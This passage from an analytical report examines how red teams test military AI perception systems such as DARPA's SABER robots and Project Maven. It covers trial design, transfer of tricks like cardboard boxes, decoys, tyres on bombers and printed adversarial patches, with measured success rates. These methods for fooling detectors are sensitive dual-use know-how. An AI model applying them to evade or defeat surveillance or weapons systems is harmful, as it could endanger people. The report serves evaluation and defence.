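3. The organisers reward new methods. A team might earn ten points for the first success with a trick nobody has used before and one point for each repeat. This step is an inference, but the Go research gives some support for it. Tseng and colleagues found the attack that won by inducing KataGo to give away stones after starting from an early adversary that had not yet learned to use rings, in order to encourage variety.

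4. Observers record every attempt, including those that fail, and note the weather. Without the failures, nobody can calculate a success rate or tell a reliable trick from a lucky one. The guide for nuclear sites likewise calls for records of all performance tests.

5. After each repair, the testers check for false alarms. This adapts the nuclear sites' limit on unwanted alarms, although applying it after every software change is an inference. If alarms occur at random, the robot has to run for three days without one to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below one a day. The test area should contain ordinary boxes, animals and moving branches, because the repair is most likely to cause alarms there.

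6. The testers repeat the old tricks, since retraining on boxes can make a detector worse at recognising people who crawl. Retests after repairs are standard at nuclear sites. At 30 attempts per trick and 20 minutes per attempt, six old tricks would take 60 hours. The NRC guide offers a cheaper option for routine checks, in which testers make one difficult attempt each week and add up the results over a year.

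7. A fresh red team attacks the repaired robot. Its members have not seen the earlier round, its recordings or the list of tricks, and they get the same time, equipment and access level as the first team. The new Go adversaries are the closest documented precedent, and applying the idea to soldiers in a field is an inference.

The last step needs a control. If a fresh team fails, the repair may have worked, or the team may have been less inventive than the first one. The organisers could instead recruit 20 teams of four, 80 soldiers in all, and randomly assign ten teams to face the old software and ten the new, without telling them which. Suppose eight teams beat the old version within a day and three beat the new one. If the repair had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time.

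The teams that face the old version can also help estimate how many weaknesses are still undiscovered. Suppose one team finds six tricks that work and another independently finds five, including three of the same ones. The second team found half of the first team's tricks, so it may have found about half of all the tricks, which would make the total about ten. Together the two teams found eight, leaving about two. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to think of the obvious tricks first.

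A single repair may be unusually good or bad, so the organisers should repeat the comparison after each of several repairs, with new teams every time. DARPA's SABER program runs repeated experiments but is not designed to do this, because it excludes defensive work. The most useful measure would be how long a new team needs to find a trick that works reliably. If the typical team needed two hours against the original robot and still needed about two hours after five repairs, the robot would be robust only to the tricks in its training, such as boxes and somersaults. If the time rose to two weeks while the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the repairs would have made the robot harder to fool with tricks its engineers had not anticipated.

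## How far findings carry over to other robots and weapons

Even a repair that works against new opponents has been shown to work on only one robot. An army that has taught a robot sentry to recognise people in boxes may next buy a self-driving vehicle, or a munition that finds and attacks tanks, and it has to decide how much of the earlier work still applies.

Four things might carry over: a particular trick, such as the cardboard box; the type of weakness behind it, such as a detector trained only on people walking upright; a measured failure rate, such as the Marines' eight successes out of eight; and the trial method. The method is the most likely to carry over, and the failure rate is the least likely. A type of weakness usually carries over to more machines than the trick that exposed it.

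### A cardboard box and three machines

| Machine | What it has to decide | What the box would do | What the box would not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry robot | Whether something is a person | Cover the outline the detector looks for | Hide movement from a motion sensor |
| Self-driving vehicle | Where it can drive | Block a narrow track, even when empty | Help the person inside, since the vehicle avoids obstacles whatever they contain |
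| Munition that hunts tanks | Whether something is a tank | Nothing, at its normal size | Hide a tank or attract the munition |

Most of these differences come from the machines' tasks. Designers may teach an off-road vehicle to push through tall grass and other light obstacles. If it treats cardboard the same way, it could run over the person inside the box, a danger the sentry does not pose. The box itself would not help against the munition, but deception is still useful. A crew could park a tank in a shed, or build a wooden dummy to draw the munition away.

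Two sentries with the same task can have different sensors. Cardboard blocks body heat as well as visible light, so a thermal camera shows only the surface of a box with a person hidden inside. Radar passes through dry cardboard and may detect the person moving. Training data can matter as much as hardware. Robots from different makers may share a weakness because their makers used the same public image collection. Two otherwise identical robots may also differ because one has had extra training in snow.

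The viewing angle can reverse a trick's effect. Someone crawling towards a ground robot has a small, low outline, but a drone overhead sees the full length of the body, which is a larger target than the head and shoulders of a person standing up.

A human who checks the output would recognise people hiding in a box, provided the robot sent the picture, but the check may be cursory. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book about Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, quotes an officer who said "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession.

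Robots also differ in how they use detections over time, and a study of ordinary cars shows how much this can matter. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published methods of hiding road signs from software on four commercial car models. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent. The study tried 30 combinations of sign, method, car and the model used to design the attack. The attacks had no effect in 28 of them and worked every time in the other two. The original paper had reported a success rate below 20 per cent for one of those two, so published rates can be too low as well as too high.

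Part of the explanation is that once a car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it, while one who wants the car to see a false sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose there are ten such moments, with independent outcomes. A hiding method that works 90 per cent of the time at each moment succeeds overall in only 35 per cent of attempts, whereas a false sign that works 10 per cent of the time at each moment succeeds in 65 per cent. The same would apply to a sentry robot that raises the alarm after a single detection. A disguise that beats its detector in most images could still fail against that robot, yet succeed against another that uses the same detector but waits for five detections in a row.

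### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

Armies used deception against enemy weapons long before detectors were trained on data. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Serbian forces set out dummy tanks and guns, and pilots flying mostly above 15,000 feet bombed some of them. NATO's review that September examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and counted 93 as successful, 9 as strikes on decoys and 19 as repeat strikes. The evidence on the remaining 60 was insufficient.

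The count remains in dispute. In May 2000, Newsweek reported that an unpublished US Air Force investigation on the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks. NATO said the Serbs had removed many of the wrecks. Some of the 93 might also have been dummies, so the number of decoy strikes could be well above nine, but the missing wrecks don't prove it. Whatever the number, the decoys fooled people, who chose the targets by eye or through a targeting camera.

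Wooden copies of American rocket launchers seem to have fooled Russian forces in Ukraine too. A Ukrainian official told the Washington Post in August 2022 that the copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones filmed them and sent their locations to ships, which fired the missiles. The number comes from Ukraine, which built the decoys and had a reason to advertise them. Because people supplied the coordinates, the episode is not evidence that the decoys could fool a missile's seeker.

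Building dummies has therefore carried over from one war to another, with different weapons and observers. It may also carry over to learned detectors, but neither case is evidence that it does.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres laid across the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels air base, about 300 miles from Ukraine. Sources disagree about what the tyres were meant to fool.

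The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* argues that Russia was worried about cruise missiles with infrared cameras. Such a missile compares its camera image with stored images of the target, which The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* calls image matching. Conventional image matching involves no training on thousands of examples. The missile scores how well the camera image fits the stored one, and rows of tyres would lower the score by changing the pattern of warm and cool areas.

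According to the first article's headline, the US military had confirmed this explanation. The headline was based on a remark in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, a public discussion. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings, calling this a "classic unclassified example". Moore was talking about learned detectors that search images from above, gave no figures, and did not mention Russia or missiles. The remark supports the idea that tyres can fool a learned detector, but it doesn't show that they have ever fooled a missile.

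Public accounts of Ukraine's drone raid on Russian air bases in June 2025 don't settle whether the tyres on some of the bombers had to fool AI or human operators. Ukraine's security service released video of drones flying over and under bombers, some of them covered in tyres. According to This Is Tucson, human operators and AI flew the drones together, with the AI following a planned route if the signal dropped. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that engineers had used old Russian aircraft in museums as training data, so that the drones would hit weak spots. The raid would be a striking failure for the disguise if the AI did the steering, but less informative if people did, because they can easily recognise a bomber under tyres. Experts quoted at the time were also unsure whether the tyres were a disguise or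 just crude protection against explosions.

### Project Maven in desert, jungle and snow

In the best-documented failures of learned detectors in military use, nobody had disguised the targets. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to find objects automatically in drone video from places such as Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan, and later expanded to satellite images. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the program, told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, she said, the algorithms struggled to recognise tanks, or anything in snow, and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off.

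York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, cites Bloomberg figures showing that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, or 30 per cent in snow. Snow also hides tanks from people, but York gives no separate figure for soldiers in snow, so it is impossible to tell how much of Maven's drop was specific to the software.

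None of these accounts defines accuracy, which could mean the share of tanks that Maven found or the share of its detections that were right (precision). Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early days in Somalia, which is a measure of precision. The figures for Ukraine may measure something else, so ranking the three countries by accuracy would be a mistake.

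A failure rate measured in one place can badly mislead a commander who applies it in another. Suppose that Maven usually finds 60 per cent of tanks but only 30 per cent in snow, and that it detects 30 real tanks in a snowy valley. A planner who used the usual rate would estimate that the valley held 50 tanks, when the best estimate is 100.

The type of weakness did carry over. Maven detected tanks from above and DARPA's robot detected people from the ground, but both were trained on a narrow range of examples and did badly outside it. Testers who had watched the Marines somersault past the robot would have had good reason to suspect that a tank detector trained in the desert would fail in some other environment, but they could not have predicted that it would fail in snow, or by how much.

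Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) states that machine-learning algorithms are reliable only in surroundings consistent with their training. Maven's repair fits that claim, since its detection scores had dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent and began to recover after contractors retrained the algorithms on satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv. Manson said this took time, which an army may not have in the opening days of a war.

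Moving software to a new machine can cause problems that are unrelated to the images it receives and that its earlier results would not predict. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson described an attempt to adapt Maven's algorithms from satellite images to drone cameras. The algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but target recognition on the drones did not succeed overall. Manson blamed late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone.

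### Printed patterns on other detectors

Engineered patterns allow cleaner experiments because researchers can show exactly the same pattern to several detectors. To be useful to most enemies, such a pattern must work on a detector they have never examined, and it must keep working after being printed and filmed.

Some evidence suggests that printing an adversarial patch removes most of its effect. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tested patches on two widely used detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Woo and Lee (2026) had better results with parked and moving cars in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They used full knowledge of a YOLOv3 detector to design patches, printed them, and filmed the cars from about 40 metres up. The table shows how much of the detector's normal confidence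 remained. The measures differ slightly, so small differences mean little.

| Patch and detector | Added to the image digitally | Printed |
|---|---|---|
| *End-to-End*, YOLOv3 | 57% | 92% |
| *End-to-End*, Faster R-CNN | 79% | 95% |
| Woo and Lee, patch on the car roof | 27% | 20–34% |
| Woo and Lee, patches on the ground around the car | 14% | 43–75% |

The patches around the car were the most effective in digital tests, but the roof patch worked better outdoors, which Woo and Lee attribute to its being consistently visible. A red team that had chosen its attack by digital tests would have taken the less effective patches into the field. The roof patch became less reliable when a drone filmed it from about 60 metres over a car park, where the detector kept between 21 and 75 per cent of its confidence.

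These numbers overstate what the calculated pattern contributed. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof reduced the detector's confidence by 29 per cent, because anything that covers a car makes it look less like a car. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed patches using two models, tested them on those and other models, and subtracted the success rate of a control patch of the same size from every result. The net gain was never more than 2.6 percentage points on the four detectors. Most of the raw effect came from simply having an object on the vehicle, so a plain sheet might have worked almost as well for an enemy without a copy of the detector.

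Shrestha and colleagues also printed their patches and found no sign that the attack still worked. They caution that their results are compatible with a real success rate as high as 13.3 per cent, which is above the 12.1 per cent predicted in simulation. At 95 per cent confidence, 21 failures in a row would give the same upper limit. The experiment was too small to distinguish an attack that had stopped working from one that worked as well as predicted.

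Two papers from April 2026 report much better transfer. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches designed using two detectors also degraded others, and still worked after printing. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches for hiding people transferred between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. The Go attack is an earlier example of transfer, since people used it successfully against several leading programs besides KataGo.

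These findings are compatible with the disappointing ones. An attack designed on several detectors has to exploit something they share, so it should carry over better than one designed on a single detector. Detectors trained on the same public image datasets probably have a lot in common. A military robot's detector may have less in common with them, because its images come from different sensors and the robot's software may store earlier detections, as the commercial cars' software did. An attack that has worked on a detector it wasn't designed on is therefore worth trying on a robot, but its published success rate is a poor estimate of how often it will work there.

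### Newer models and more sensors

Much of this evidence may be out of date. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, Maven's early algorithms were older, and modern detectors have trained on far more images. An enemy's analysts may be improving too. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that nobody could expect an inflatable F-35 to pass for a real one any more, because the algorithms examining it were so advanced. He wanted decoys that imitated an aircraft's signature and daily routine.

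Better models have probably made some tricks obsolete, but a Dutch defence laboratory found the old type of weakness in a newer detector. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects from written descriptions, on 360 pictures of 15 kinds of military vehicle without camouflage. They then tested it on real photographs of vehicles under branches, netting and a covering designed to work against several kinds of sensor. Performance dropped substantially, even though most vehicles remained clearly visible. The main problem was telling similar types apart once the camouflage had covered their details.

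A detector that confuses two kinds of tank might pass a trial in one system and fail in another. The confusion does little harm in a robot that only has to report that a vehicle is coming, but in a munition that must attack enemy tanks and spare friendly ones, it could kill a friendly crew.

Stein and colleagues partly remedied the problem by using image generators to add camouflage to the training pictures, which required few or no real pictures of camouflage. This raised the detector's score by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 100. The gain for the specialised covering was only 4.4 points, even after they had adjusted a generator using real examples. Their training set had only 24 pictures of each vehicle, so a military with thousands might start from a better position. Most of their test photographs were close-ups taken from the ground,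 which are easier for a detector than most views a munition would have.

Other recent work supports the same conclusion, but with less evidence from the field. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that patches designed for older detectors could also affect models built on transformers, the newer type of network, but it did not test printed patches. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested clothing patterns that resemble ordinary camouflage against YOLO versions 9 to 12. These four versions belong to one family, so success against them is weaker evidence that the patterns carry over than success against an unrelated detector would be.

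Newer models may also be too large to run on the robots. DARPA told SABER's bidders to assume that its drone would carry a small model, not a large general-purpose one trained on a vast range of material. General progress in AI will reach such a drone only as fast as engineers can fit newer models onto a small onboard computer.

Combining sensors can defeat a trick that works on only one of them, but the benefit depends on how their outputs are combined. Suppose a sentry robot has a colour camera and a thermal camera whose errors are independent. Each detects 90 per cent of approaching people and reacts to 2 per cent of harmless objects. A disguise then cuts the colour camera's detection rate to 5 per cent but does not affect the thermal camera.

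| Rule for an alarm | Walkers detected | Disguised people detected | Harmless objects that set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cameras must agree | 81% | 4.5% | 0.04% |
| Either camera is enough | 99% | 90.5% | 4% |

Designers who want few false alarms are likely to prefer a rule that requires both cameras to detect a target, but an opponent can then escape detection by fooling whichever camera is easier to fool. A second robot with identical cameras would resist the same disguise if it accepted a detection from either one. Cost also limits the number of sensors. Manson told The Wire China that some of the American boats running recognition software had a single camera, and that a drop of sea spray could interrupt its tracking.

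### What SABER can learn from two systems

DARPA asserts in its slides that the methods developed in SABER "should be applicable to new battlefield systems", because the ground vehicle and the drone differ in five characteristics that affect attacks on AI.

| Characteristic | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Point of view | Ground | Air |
| Lighting | Surroundings and its own lights | Surroundings only |
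| Sensors | Colour and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar, radar, vegetation sensing | Colour camera, optional thermal camera |
| Movement | Two dimensions, constrained | Three dimensions, unconstrained |
| How an attack can reach it | Along predictable paths | From any direction |

Choosing two very different systems is sensible, because a method that works on both probably doesn't depend on a peculiarity of one vehicle. But two successes are weak evidence of how many other systems the method would defeat. Even if DARPA had drawn both at random from all the military's robots, a method that works on only 22 per cent of them would have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on both.

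Failures would be harder to interpret. If a method works on the vehicle but not on the drone, any of the five differences between them could be responsible. With two levels for each characteristic, there are 32 possible combinations, and SABER will test two. Those two cover 20 of the 40 ways to pair a level of one characteristic with a level of another. SABER will not test, for example, a slow drone that follows a road or a ground robot with only a colour camera.

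The table also omits some of the factors that matter most to whether an attack carries over, including the training data, the model's design and the task. Neither exercise includes a robot whose main job is to detect people approaching it. DARPA told bidders that a human would supervise the systems' decisions, so the results may not apply to a weapon that acts without human supervision. DARPA will score the vehicle exercise by average speed and the drone exercise by missions completed, so a 40 per cent loss of speed is not equivalent to a 40 per cent loss of missions.

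DARPA told one bidder that it wanted attacks that could be "generic", meaning usable on a variety of systems. It told another that contractors could propose separate solutions for the vehicle and the drone, such as an attack on the lidar of one and the camera of the other. If contractors do this, SABER could succeed in both exercises without any attack carrying over from one system to the other.

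The claim is more convincing if it applies to the trial method. Giving a team a target, a time limit and a chance to learn from its failures should work on almost any machine, although the details have to change. Opponents win against the sentry by touching it, while they might have to delay the vehicle by an hour. Testers can mount a flying munition's seeker on an aircraft, fly it over real and dummy tanks, and record which ones it would have attacked, since they can't ask anyone to walk up to the munition. Nuclear sites already use one basic procedure on sensors as different as microwave beams and tensioned wires.

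DARPA could test the rest of its claim at little extra cost. The drone exercise begins after the red team has spent nine months attacking the ground vehicle. The red team could start by trying its best methods from those months on the drone, unchanged, and counting how many still work. It could then lend its complete toolkit to a separate team, which would have a week to use it against a third robot that nobody in the program has seen, such as a sentry.
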